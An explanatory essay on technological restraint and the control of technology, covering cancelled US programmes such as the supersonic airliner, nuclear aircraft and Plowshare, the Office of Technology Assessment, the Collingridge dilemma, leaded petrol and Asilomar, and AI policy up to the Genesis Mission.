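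MacKenzie (1996) argued in *Knowing Machines* that a technical trend can be a self-fulfilling prophecy. Supercomputer designers in the 1970s and 1980s expected speeds to rise about tenfold every five years, so the designer of the ETA10 decided that it must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. An expert told him that better chips would make it four times as fast, and he got the remaining factor of 2.5 by using multiple processors together. He also aimed no higher than the forecast, because a more ambitious machine would have cost more and risked failure.

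Some people disliked the growing accuracy of missiles but did not oppose it, because they assumed that no agreement could stop it. Their silence made it easier for the trend to continue. MacKenzie did not claim that belief alone can make a prediction come true, and he accepted that many predictions fail for physical reasons. But his account gives a reason to ask who is paying for a trend before calling it inevitable.

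### Whether weapons knowledge can be lost

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented, despite the common view that they cannot be. Much of the skill needed to design them is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and cannot write it all down, as with riding a bicycle. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, their skill would be lost, and later designers would have to reinvent much of it.

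In May 1942 Oppenheimer thought that three experienced physicists, with perhaps as many younger ones, could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Three years later the Los Alamos laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. The Soviet Union had Klaus Fuchs's detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945 and set out to copy it, but still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

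The Soviet delay is weaker evidence than it looks, because producing the plutonium took so much of the effort. Better support came in the 2000s, when the American weapons agency needed to make a material code-named Fogbank again for ageing warheads. It had kept few records, and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. The agency spent years and tens of millions of dollars relearning the process. It succeeded, though it had a working laboratory system and many related skills to draw on.

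MacKenzie and Spinardi raised similar reservations themselves. Anyone starting again would know that the task is possible, which nobody knew for certain in 1942. The nuclear power industry would keep some of the relevant skills alive, and a crude weapon might need less skill than the ones governments have built. They concluded that the loss of skills would slow rearmament and give other countries more time to notice it. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, extends the idea from skills to the whole weapons complex, including its materials and institutions. Disarmament would then be hard to reverse because a government would have to rebuild all of it.

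### What counts as restraint

Technological restraint is a decision not to develop, or to stop developing, something that is feasible and attractive to someone. This excludes the many technologies that disappear because they are useless or too expensive. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a stricter definition, collecting cases in which somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would not directly affect them.

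Few decisions clearly meet the stricter test, because governments usually have several reasons for stopping a programme. The five programmes here are all American, and the dollar figures are not adjusted for inflation.

| Programme | Ended | Spent by then | Restraint? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | 1961 | About $1 billion | Hardly | Yes, for aircraft |
| Biological weapons | 1969 | About $700 million | Yes, at a low price | In the United States |
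| Apollo landings | Cut short in 1970 | $19.4 billion for the whole programme | No | No landing since 1972 |
| Supersonic airliner | 1971 | About $1 billion | Partly | Yes, but others built one |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions | 1977 | About $770 million | Partly | Yes |

### The supersonic airliner

Airliners flew at about 200 miles an hour in the mid-1930s and almost 600 by the end of the 1950s. Anyone extending that trend would have expected supersonic airliners next, and in June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would develop one. The government agreed to pay most of the cost because Boeing and the airlines would not risk so much of their own money.

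The main environmental objection to the American supersonic airliner was the sonic boom, the shock wave heard on the ground when an aircraft flies faster than sound. In 1964 the aviation regulator had military jets make 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months. At the end, about a quarter of the people questioned said they could not learn to live with them. William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded a league against the boom in 1967, and environmental groups joined him. Senator William Proxmire attacked the subsidy. A panel appointed by President Nixon and led by the physicist Richard Garwin advised him to drop the project. Nixon kept supporting it, but the Senate voted 51 to 46 against further money in March 1971. A last attempt to revive the project failed that May.

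The cancellation of Boeing's supersonic airliner was partly an act of restraint. Boeing and the unions wanted the aircraft, the engineering was difficult but feasible, and concerns about noise and possible damage to the atmosphere clearly won votes against it. But Congress could stop the project simply by refusing to fund it, which wouldn't have worked on a technology that investors were eager to finance.

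Supporters of an American supersonic airliner had warned that Europe would take the market. *Just Say No to Tech Determinism*, in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts the American decision not to build one with the British and French decision to go ahead with Concorde. Concorde flew passengers until 2003, so the American refusal did not prevent the technology. But Europe gained little commercially, because only 14 Concordes entered service, all with the British and French state airlines, and taxpayers never recovered the development cost. The United States had reduced Concorde's market in 1973 by banning civil supersonic flight over its land.

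The American decision has lasted more than half a century, but it may not be permanent. In June 2025, President Trump ordered the regulator to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land, and private firms are again trying to build supersonic airliners, now ones that make quieter booms.

### The nuclear-powered aircraft

In 1946 the Army Air Forces began work on a nuclear-powered bomber meant to stay in the air for days. The difficulty was protecting the crew, because reactor shielding is heavy and aircraft need to be light. In the mid-1950s an adapted bomber flew 47 times with a small reactor on board, but the reactor never powered it. Engineers in Idaho also ran jet engines on nuclear heat in ground tests.

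The American programme to build a nuclear-powered bomber continued for years without a convincing aircraft. In December 1958 the magazine *Aviation Week* reported that the Soviet Union was already flying one. The report was false, but it helped the programme's supporters. President Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961, telling Congress that after nearly 15 years and about $1 billion, a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote prospect. By then, tankers could refuel ordinary bombers in the air, and long-range missiles could do much of the bombers' job.

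The risk that a nuclear-powered aircraft would crash and scatter radioactive material was a real objection. But the government had a better weapon for the same purpose, so it lost little by stopping, and the project ended mostly because the aircraft had no use. The case does show that a programme with money and a supposed rival can still lose momentum. The Soviet Union flew its own test reactor in the 1960s and also abandoned the idea.

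Nobody has since flown an aircraft on nuclear power, but work on nuclear-powered missiles continued. The United States tested a nuclear engine for an unmanned missile and cancelled it in 1964. In October 2025 Russia said that its own nuclear-powered cruise missile had flown for about 15 hours. A missile without a crew needs much less shielding, so the strongest technical reason for stopping work on the aircraft in 1961 did not apply to missiles.

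### Apollo after the landing

NASA had already built or ordered most of the equipment for the last three Moon landings when the government cancelled them in 1970. Dropping two of them saved only about $40 million in that year's budget. NASA had made the larger decision in 1968, when it stopped ordering Saturn V rockets. In 1969 a group under Vice President Spiro Agnew offered Nixon plans that included a landing on Mars in the 1980s. Nixon chose none of them, and in January 1972 he approved a reusable shuttle that could not travel beyond Earth orbit.

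The United States stopped landing people on the Moon after Apollo had reached its goal and, with the Soviet Union beaten, lost most of its political purpose. The war in Vietnam was also expensive, and the near-disaster of Apollo 13 in April 1970 reminded officials that another flight might kill its crew. None of these reasons involved harm to people outside the programme.

Apollo's end is still useful evidence about whether societies can control technology. Its roughly 400,000 workers and its contractors in most states had strong reasons to keep it going, and it had a plan for the next twenty years, but Congress and two presidents wound it down within a few years. The momentum Hughes described is weaker when one customer pays for everything and loses interest.

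The decision also proved hard to reverse. Nobody has walked on the Moon since December 1972, and NASA's inspector general has estimated that the effort to return would cost $93 billion by 2025. Some of the skill had also disappeared. When young NASA engineers took apart one of the Saturn V's F-1 engines in the early 2010s, they found that its builders had made many small adjustments by hand that the drawings did not record. MacKenzie and Spinardi described this kind of loss, and in Apollo's case nobody had intended it.

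### Explosions for peaceful purposes

Project Plowshare began in 1957, when the Atomic Energy Commission set out to use nuclear explosions for digging and mining. Edward Teller was its best-known advocate. Common Dreams' *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons* cites his wish to dig seaports with hydrogen bombs as a bad idea that people simply abandoned, and argues that people ignore useless technology without anyone having to suppress it.

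In 1958 Edward Teller's laboratory proposed using nuclear explosions to blast a harbour at Cape Thompson in Alaska, about 30 miles from the Inupiat village of Point Hope. The villagers objected, and biologists hired by the US Atomic Energy Commission warned that fallout would pass from lichen to caribou and then to the people who ate them. The Commission shelved the plan in 1962. That July it tested the method in Nevada with an explosion that moved about 12 million tons of earth but sent fallout across several states.

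The Commission then set off nuclear explosions in New Mexico in 1967 and in Colorado in 1969 and 1973 to try to release natural gas from tight rock. Gas flowed, but it was slightly radioactive, and no company sold it to households. In 1974 Colorado's voters amended the state constitution to require a referendum before any further nuclear explosion there. Plowshare ended in 1977 after 27 tests.

Poor economics contributed a great deal to the failure of American plans for civilian nuclear explosions, since the gas wells never looked likely to be profitable. But the technology had some uses. The Soviet Union carried out about 120 such explosions between 1965 and 1988, and in 1966 one of them sealed a gas well that had burned for almost three years. Some American uses failed because people refused to live with the fallout. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists nuclear explosions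 in construction only as a plausible case that its researchers have not investigated, which seems appropriately cautious.

The halt has lasted. The Soviet Union also stopped, but not until 11 years after the United States, shortly before ending all its nuclear tests.

### Biological weapons

The United States had worked on biological weapons since 1943. By the late 1960s it had stockpiled them, and large field trials had persuaded the military that they could work. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced them completely, whatever other countries did, and ordered the stockpiles destroyed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to keep some capacity. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had argued for renunciation to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, and public anger was growing after an Army nerve-gas test in Utah apparently killed thousands of sheep.

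The United States gave up a working weapon that some of its own officers wanted, so this is the clearest case of restraint among the five. But Nixon's reasons were mostly self-interested. America had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it gained little from biological ones. A cheap weapon of mass killing would help poorer states more, and they could learn how to make one from American research. The case probably doesn't meet AI Impacts' stricter definition, because Nixon was worried partly about harm to his own country.

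The renunciation helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in April 1972. The treaty banned the development and possession of such weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, deaths that Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

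The convention failed to restrain the Soviet Union, probably because Soviet leaders expected to escape detection and may also have assumed that the United States was cheating. The United States still kept to its decision. It could tolerate being deceived because its security did not depend on matching the Soviet programme. This case is therefore a poor model for a technology that would give a cheater a decisive lead. The ban did make it disreputable to have the weapons, and no government now openly claims to have them.

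### Counting what nobody built

Five famous programmes cannot show how often governments refuse a technology. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people underestimate how common such cases are. He has listed about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though he says that many need much more study. Unbuilt weapons get less attention than new ones, and some may never have been recorded. Few people know, for example, that Teller had plans for a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

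This kind of selection bias can be large. Suppose governments built 100 dangerous technologies and refused to build 50 others, and historians know of 90 that were built but only 10 that were refused. Refusals would then seem to be 10 per cent of all cases, when the true share is a third. People may also misread the refusals they do know about, by assuming that a government stopped because the technology could not have worked. Maas thinks this assumption is sometimes wrong.

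But it is just as easy to overcount restraint by including technologies that failed because of bad luck or because they were poor products. Maas's examples include mechanised sawmills, which English investors avoided for centuries because they mistakenly thought Parliament had banned them. Nobody had decided to delay the technology. He also attributes the decline of early electric cars to a preference for petrol cars, which were seen as more masculine and better for touring. That may have contributed, but weak batteries and the arrival of electric starters for petrol engines probably mattered more. His longer list includes nuclear-powered aircraft, which were abandoned mostly because of their cost and lack of a military use.

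A delayed technology can also look like a prevented one if historians judge too early. Suppose each refused technology has a 3 per cent chance of being built each year. After 30 years, about 40 per cent would still be unbuilt, and a historian might call them prevented. After 100 years, only about 5 per cent would still be unbuilt. Electric cars, for example, came back after most of a century. Maas also cites Japan's 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns. Historians doubt that it was really a ban, since the shoguns restricted guns without abolishing them, and Japan rearmed quickly once foreign warships arrived. A delay can still be worth having, and sometimes it is all that people want, as with the pause in gene-splicing experiments before the Asilomar conference of 1975.

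Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether a technology was stopped. In 1985 a careful scholar would probably have listed the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, perhaps with a note about the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* uses the Soviet bioweapons programme as its best example of a government doing in secret what most people consider unethical.

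That analysis draws on three cases that Jeffrey Heninger studied in more detail: nuclear power, experiments in artificially cooling the planet, and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. In each, society gave up benefits that may have been worth billions of dollars a year or more. AI Impacts attributes much of this restraint to social norms backed by regulation. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission during the Covid-19 pandemic would have risked its survival as well as a fine. Regulators also have more incentive to block than to approve, because the public blames them for approving something that goes wrong but seldom for blocking something useful.

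The main weakness of this evidence, which AI Impacts itself points out, is that the benefits to society were huge but it is unclear who could have collected them. Much of the gain from replacing coal with nuclear power would have gone to people who breathe cleaner air, who do not pay the company that builds the reactor. If no particular firm or government stood to gain very much, the temptation was smaller than the total benefit suggests and easier to resist.

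The study of nuclear power also suggests how a delay can sustain itself. Builders normally learn to cut costs as they build more. From about 1970, American regulation and public opposition made each reactor more expensive and reduced the number built, so builders had fewer chances to learn. Reactors stayed expensive, which became another reason not to order them. France kept building reactors and got most of its electricity from them by the late 1980s.

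## Whether harm can be foreseen in time to act

Congress stopped the American supersonic airliner at a convenient time, after people had heard sonic booms but before any airline owned the aircraft. More often, a harm becomes obvious only after a technology has customers, factories and a lobby. Optimists hoped to avoid this through technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely effects before it spreads. They reasoned that if engineers could work out in advance how to land on the Moon, experts might also be able to work out what a new pesticide would do to people living near the fields.

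### An early warning for Congress

Members of Congress in the 1960s voted on large technical programmes with little scientific advice of their own. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees often relied on "the very scientists who will spend the money", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. In 1967 Emilio Daddario, who chaired a House subcommittee on science, introduced a bill to create a board that would identify the side effects of applied research early enough to prevent them.

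Daddario expected such studies to concentrate on short-term effects that scientists could measure and predict reliably enough to be useful, and to leave aside slow changes in people's values and attitudes. A 1900 study of the car on these terms might have covered accidents and exhaust fumes, but probably not the growth of suburbs.

At Daddario's request, a panel led by the Harvard physicist Harvey Brooks wrote the National Academy of Sciences' *Technology* (1969). The panel had meant to start with past failures and ask how people could have done better. It gave up that plan because technologies differed so much that no reasonable number of cases would be representative. If so, studying past failures may not help much in predicting the next one.

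In the chapter *Approaches and Recommendations*, the panel proposed a body able "to study and to recommend but not to act". The panel thought that an agency with a veto over new technology would face political pressure it could not resist, and that elected politicians should choose between conflicting interests. It wanted assessors to give priority to irreversible effects and to projects about to receive a lot of money.

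The panel also acknowledged that assessment had risks. Assessors might block useful technologies, because it is easier to foresee a difficulty than the invention that will overcome it. A good forecast might also help the wrong people. In the panel's example, schools could either receive educational television from a central station or keep programs on cartridges for teachers to use as they liked. Officials who learned from a forecast that cartridges would weaken their control might oppose them.

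Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, and Daddario became its first director. Six senators and six representatives, drawn equally from the two parties, oversaw it. Committees requested most of its studies, and the office set out options without recommending one. It had no power to stop any technology, though some defenders of free enterprise feared it would practise "technology arrestment".

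### The lie detector, sixty years on

One of the office's studies was about the polygraph, which records changes in blood pressure, breathing and sweating while someone answers questions. John Larson, a California police officer, first used his version on a real crime in 1921. By 1983 the Defense Department wanted to test more of its staff, and that March President Reagan signed a directive that would let agencies use the polygraph to investigate leaks and punish employees who refused to take the test.

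Jack Brooks and Frank Horton, the senior Democrat and Republican on a House committee, asked the Office of Technology Assessment whether polygraph tests worked. The office responded in November 1983 with *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing*. Its staff reviewed existing research instead of running new experiments. They separated studies of real investigations from experiments in which volunteers committed mock crimes, and surveyed federal agencies about their use of polygraphs. At the committee's request, the office left out privacy, ethics and constitutional questions.

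In ten studies of real investigations, examiners correctly identified an average of 86 per cent of guilty people, but also judged 19 per cent of innocent people to be lying. A test with these error rates might be useful when there are two suspects and other evidence, but it is too inaccurate for screening a large workforce. If ten people in an agency of 10,000 were leaking secrets, the test would flag about nine of them, along with about 1,900 innocent people. Even this estimate assumes that the test works as well in screening as in criminal cases, and the office found very little evidence that it does.

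Congress did use the study. In the same month, the House Committee on Government Operations published *The Administration's Initiatives to Expand Polygraph Use and Impose Lifelong Censorship* (1983), whose title makes its opposition clear. Congress had already frozen the Pentagon's plans until the following April, and the administration shelved the polygraph part of Reagan's directive in early 1984. But Congress then allowed the Pentagon a limited screening programme.

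Private employers were a bigger problem. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the office had estimated that employers outside the federal government gave more than a million tests a year for hiring. The House Committee on Education and Labor (1987) held a hearing on the machine's accuracy. In 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using it to screen applicants, but exempted the government.

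The polygraph study was useful, but it was hardly an early warning, since the polygraph had been in use for six decades. This was not unusual. A survey for the National Science Foundation, reported in 1975, found that nine out of ten technology assessments began with a problem somebody had already noticed, and one in ten with a new technology. The polygraph study also helped Congress restrict a device that was already in wide use, which was fairly easy because employers could go back to interviews and references the next day.

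### Why Congress closed the office

Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 and set out to cut Congress's running costs. Ron Packard, who chaired the relevant House subcommittee, praised the staff of the Office of Technology Assessment but said that other agencies could do the same work. The House voted to move the office's functions to the Congressional Research Service. A Senate committee objected that this would harm the Service, and the transfer never happened. The office closed on 29 September 1995, according to its own publication *The OTA Legacy*, and had run on about $21 million in its last full year.

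Some of the complaints went back to a paper the office published in 1984, in which the physicist Ashton Carter was very sceptical of Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused the office of trying to discredit the plan. Three reviewers chosen by the office's director supported Carter, but Heritage thought they were unsympathetic to missile defence too. The National Academy's panel had hoped that an office without powers would seem neutral, but an office that tells Congress a weapon the president favours will not work will look partisan to his supporters, even if it is right.

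Packard's charge of duplication looks weak in hindsight. After the Office of Technology Assessment closed, Congress asked the National Academies for more studies for a couple of years, then returned to its earlier practice. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, began technology assessments in 2002 and had produced only 16 by 2019. The charge that the closed office's reports came too late is more serious, because many took 18 months or more and Congress had sometimes voted by then. Congress never repealed the law that created the office. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to reopen it, but the final budget left the money out.

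### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, thought that faster reports would not be enough. In *The social control of technology* (1980), he described what he called the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has "become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

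Better forecasting does not remove the problem, because many of the effects do not exist yet and will depend on who buys the technology, what they do with it and what other people build around it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, similarly argues that new technologies are still changing and show their effects only as people deploy them on a larger scale. A forecaster would therefore need evidence from the expansion that the forecast is supposed to guide.

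Collingridge drew on the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought people learn mainly by discovering their mistakes. If mistakes are inevitable, a government should prefer decisions it can correct. Collingridge called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost", and wanted it to be low. He also wanted people to find errors quickly, keep alternatives available, and keep checking old technologies as well as new ones. Large projects with long lead times and specialised equipment do badly by these standards, even when they would be cheaper if everything went to plan.

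A small example, with invented figures, shows the trade-off. Suppose a region is expected to need ten units of electricity in ten years. One large power station would cost 100 but has to be ordered now. Ten small ones would cost 12 each, and the region can order them as demand appears. If the forecast is right, the small stations cost 120, but if only half the electricity is needed they cost 60, while the large one still costs 100. With a probability *p* that demand is only half the forecast, the small stations cost on average

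120 − 60*p*

which is less than 100 when *p* is more than 1/3. The planner does not need a better forecast to make this choice, only a rough idea of how often such forecasts fail.

Collingridge thought that energy planners tended to make a mistake he called the "hedging circle". They feared shortages more than surpluses, so they assumed generous growth in demand and built large power stations to meet it. Consumers then adjusted to the plentiful supply, which made the forecast seem right. But demand sometimes falls short of the forecast, as it did in Washington State, where public utilities began five nuclear reactors in the 1970s, finished one, and defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds in 1983.

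Collingridge wanted inventors to try things in ways that let other people change their minds. He did not ask them to prove that their products were safe, although a government that followed his advice would certainly refuse some large projects at the start. People nevertheless often take his dilemma as an argument for strict early regulation. Adam Thierer, who opposes such regulation, reads it that way in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), and connects it with the complaint that innovation moves faster than the law.

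### Lead in petrol

Collingridge used leaded petrol as a case of entrenchment, which happens when other technologies adapt to one product until nobody can change it without changing them too. In 1921 engineers at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. Car makers then designed engines with higher compression, which needed fuel more resistant to knocking, and refiners came to rely on lead to make it. By the 1960s nearly all American petrol contained lead.

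So far this fits the dilemma well, but the early part of the story does not. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, and several cities and states banned leaded petrol. In April 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the petrol before the public and the government noticed. He made this prediction when the petrol had been on sale for only two years, and 55 years before Collingridge described the dilemma. The manufacturer stopped selling the petrol in May 1925 while a government committee examined the danger.

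Given seven months, the committee studied about 250 men, including drivers and garage workers. In January 1926 it reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that harm might appear after longer exposure and asked for more research at public expense. The government did not fund any. For about forty years most of the research came instead from Robert Kehoe, a doctor whose laboratory was funded by the lead industry. According to Genus and Stirling, his findings led to a mistaken threshold for safe exposure, and Collingridge used the term "Kehoe problem" for the domination of a field by a few experts.

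Collingridge's remedies would have cost little in 1926. Officials could have paid scientists with no connection to the industry to test the blood of ordinary city dwellers for lead every few years. They could also have kept alcohol and benzol in use, since these fuels reduced knocking too. But someone with authority had to want to know whether the lead was causing harm. In 1969, the National Academy of Sciences included tetraethyl lead in a list of technologies whose growth deserved assessment, 46 years after it went on the market.

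Removing lead from petrol was slow but less disruptive than the word "entrenched" suggests. From 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters, which lead destroys, so petrol stations had to sell unleaded fuel. Regulators also reduced the lead in leaded petrol, and a ban on its use in road vehicles took effect in 1996. Average blood lead levels in Americans had already fallen by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

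### The pause before Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and they tried to act before any harm had occurred. They usually put the combined, or recombinant, DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some worried that a harmless strain might pick up dangerous genes and escape from the laboratory.

In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria genes they did not naturally have, for making toxins or resisting antibiotics. The other put genes from animal viruses, including some linked to cancer, into DNA that could multiply in bacteria. Biologists largely complied. About 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, then met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next.

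The meeting extended the pause for the most dangerous experiments but let most of the others go ahead with precautions, after a pause of seven months. *Issues in Science and Technology* describes the outcome as an extension of the pause, which is not true of the experiments that went ahead. The scientists matched the precautions to the estimated danger. Low-risk work needed only ordinary good practice, and riskier work needed sealed cabinets and filtered air, or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into rules in June 1976, but the rules bound only the researchers it funded.

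On the evening the federal rules appeared, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, held a public hearing on whether the city should allow the work. A board of residents met twice a week through the autumn and questioned the scientists. The city's own law, passed in February 1977, added regular inspections and a biohazards committee to the federal requirements. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so the extra rules evidently did not drive the work away.

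This is close to what Collingridge recommended a few years later. The scientists began with strict limits that were easy to relax, and relaxed them once tests suggested that the danger was smaller than they had feared. In one test, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and found that the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. From 1979 the National Institutes of Health loosened the rules considerably. Nobody knows how many accidents the precautions prevented, and it may be none. Some laboratories lost a year or two of work, which seems reasonable for learning how dangerous the research was.

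But the circumstances were unusually favourable. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public grants, and nobody yet had a product to sell. The organisers also kept the agenda narrow by leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans. Soviet scientists attended the conference while their government was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme, which went on to use the new methods to make germs resistant to antibiotics. The conference handled accidents well because everyone there wanted to avoid them, but it made no provision for people who would cause harm on purpose.

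### Harms foreseen and harms without a remedy

Henderson had told the people in charge what might happen with lead, so the dilemma can excuse them too easily by suggesting that they lacked information. An industry that profits from a product will usually demand stronger evidence before accepting a restriction, and it may control the research that would provide that evidence. Better foresight does little to solve this problem. Winner points out that technologies have unintended consequences, but some people may expect a consequence even if nobody intends it.

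Collingridge knew that experts could be biased and wanted more open criticism of them. Genus and Stirling object that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how to give those people real influence over powerful firms and ministries. Cambridge gave affected people that influence, but only within one city, where residents could threaten a ban.

His warning signs can also miss a danger, because many small purchases can become as hard to reverse as one big plant. Leaded petrol, for example, had a few grams of additive per gallon and was sold at ordinary pumps, so a regulator looking for large, inflexible projects with long lead times would have ignored it.

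Trial and error works badly when the error takes a long time to appear. If the number of people using a technology doubles every two years and the illness it causes takes ten years to develop, it will have 32 times as many users when the first cases appear as when those patients were first exposed. Some harm is also permanent. Taking lead out of petrol protected later children but did not restore the intelligence that earlier children had lost.

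Collingridge advised societies to avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps. This is sensible advice for a single government choosing a power station, but it is much harder to follow when rivals are taking the large step anyway. He also listed competition among the things that make people slow to correct mistakes. His remedy therefore assumes some control over the pace of development, which societies often lack.

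### The dilemma applied to AI

The *International AI Safety Report*, written by nearly 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in January 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma" very close to Collingridge's. Governments that act on limited evidence may choose useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for better evidence, a sudden advance may leave them unprepared. The report discusses early warning systems, in which a company agrees beforehand what it will do if tests reveal a dangerous ability. Such a system shortens the delay between discovering a harm and acting on it, if the tests find the ability and the company keeps its word.

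Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that insisting on strong evidence before regulating can postpone action indefinitely, as it did with tobacco, particularly when the companies hold much of the evidence. They proposed starting with rules that produce information, such as requiring companies to report on their models and let outsiders examine them. The 1926 committee's request for public research on lead had the same aim, but it failed because it wasn't binding.

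Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed the urgency in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expected AI to take decades to change the economy because hospitals, courts and firms reorganise slowly, leaving time to notice and correct mistakes. They preferred measures that make society more resilient whatever happens. Their argument is persuasive for uses that need an institution's approval, but less so for criminals who can use a new model on the day it appears.

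Some AI systems are also much harder to control after release than others. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw or change it within hours. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy and nobody can recall every copy. By Collingridge's standard, publishing the weights needs much stronger justification than offering the same model as a service, even if the two look equally safe on the day of release. But publishing also has a benefit he valued, because it lets independent researchers look for faults.

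The harm from facial recognition was easy to find. Issues in Science and Technology reports that the US standards agency tested nearly 200 algorithms and found large differences in error rates between groups, with false matches sometimes a hundred times more common for West African men than for Eastern European men. American police forces kept buying commercial systems without common standards or oversight, and officers have wrongly arrested several Black men after false matches.

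## The proposal for an AI crash programme

In 2024 a group of advisers to the US Congress proposed that the government organise the development of advanced AI, as it had once organised the building of the atomic bomb. This would give the state a much larger role than it has when police forces buy face-recognition software developed by companies.

### "Manhattan Project 2"

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) opens by calling on Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to win a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Commission studies trade and security relations with China, and cannot fund such a project or order anyone to start it. It described AGI as AI that at least equals people in every kind of thinking and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

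The Commission wanted Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill orders for it before all others. Kennedy gave Apollo the same rating in 1962.

The Commission did not ask for a government laboratory or a secret town. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the Manhattan and Apollo projects had also worked through contracts with industry. He was largely right, since DuPont built the Hanford reactors and North American Aviation built Apollo's command module. But DuPont had no bomb business, whereas today's AI companies have products, investors and plans that may conflict with what a government wants.

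In *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, Cleveland (2024) announced that the members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had approved the whole report unanimously. The same day, a freelance journalist objected in The Obsolete Newsletter that the commissioners were calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". In the Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), the item on competition with China in advanced technology is classified, but the published items include a national goal for quantum computing by 2030.

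Meanwhile, on 28 February 2025, the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, visited Oak Ridge, where Groves had built his uranium plants, and declared that the country was "at the start of Manhattan Project 2". His plans were more modest. According to WPLN, his department would promote nuclear energy at Oak Ridge, mainly to supply power for AI. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025) also reports a joint session for more than 1,000 of its scientists and OpenAI employees.

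### What the Genesis Mission pays for

The government's closest equivalent to a new Manhattan Project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It directs the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and the government's scientific data in a single platform. Researchers would use the platform to train AI models for particular sciences and to build AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) that test hypotheses and automate laboratory work.

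The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. Trump did not set a goal of reaching AGI or superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The order also provided no money. It refers seven times to the need for Congress to provide funds, while Groves had nearly unlimited funding.

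In March 2026 the Department of Energy offered $293 million for work on the challenges, which by then numbered 26. Small teams could expect $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams*. The department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 278 winning projects. Universities led 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies only 19. The largest was a three-year, $60 million project to use AI to build and run nuclear plants more cheaply. MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* mentions others on storing nuclear waste, predicting space weather and separating rare earth metals.

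In October the Department of Energy added twelve larger awards worth $159 million. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation of an experimental fusion machine, a database of RNA structures and a tool for designing microchips that can survive radiation. These and some smaller awards brought the first year's total to 297 projects.

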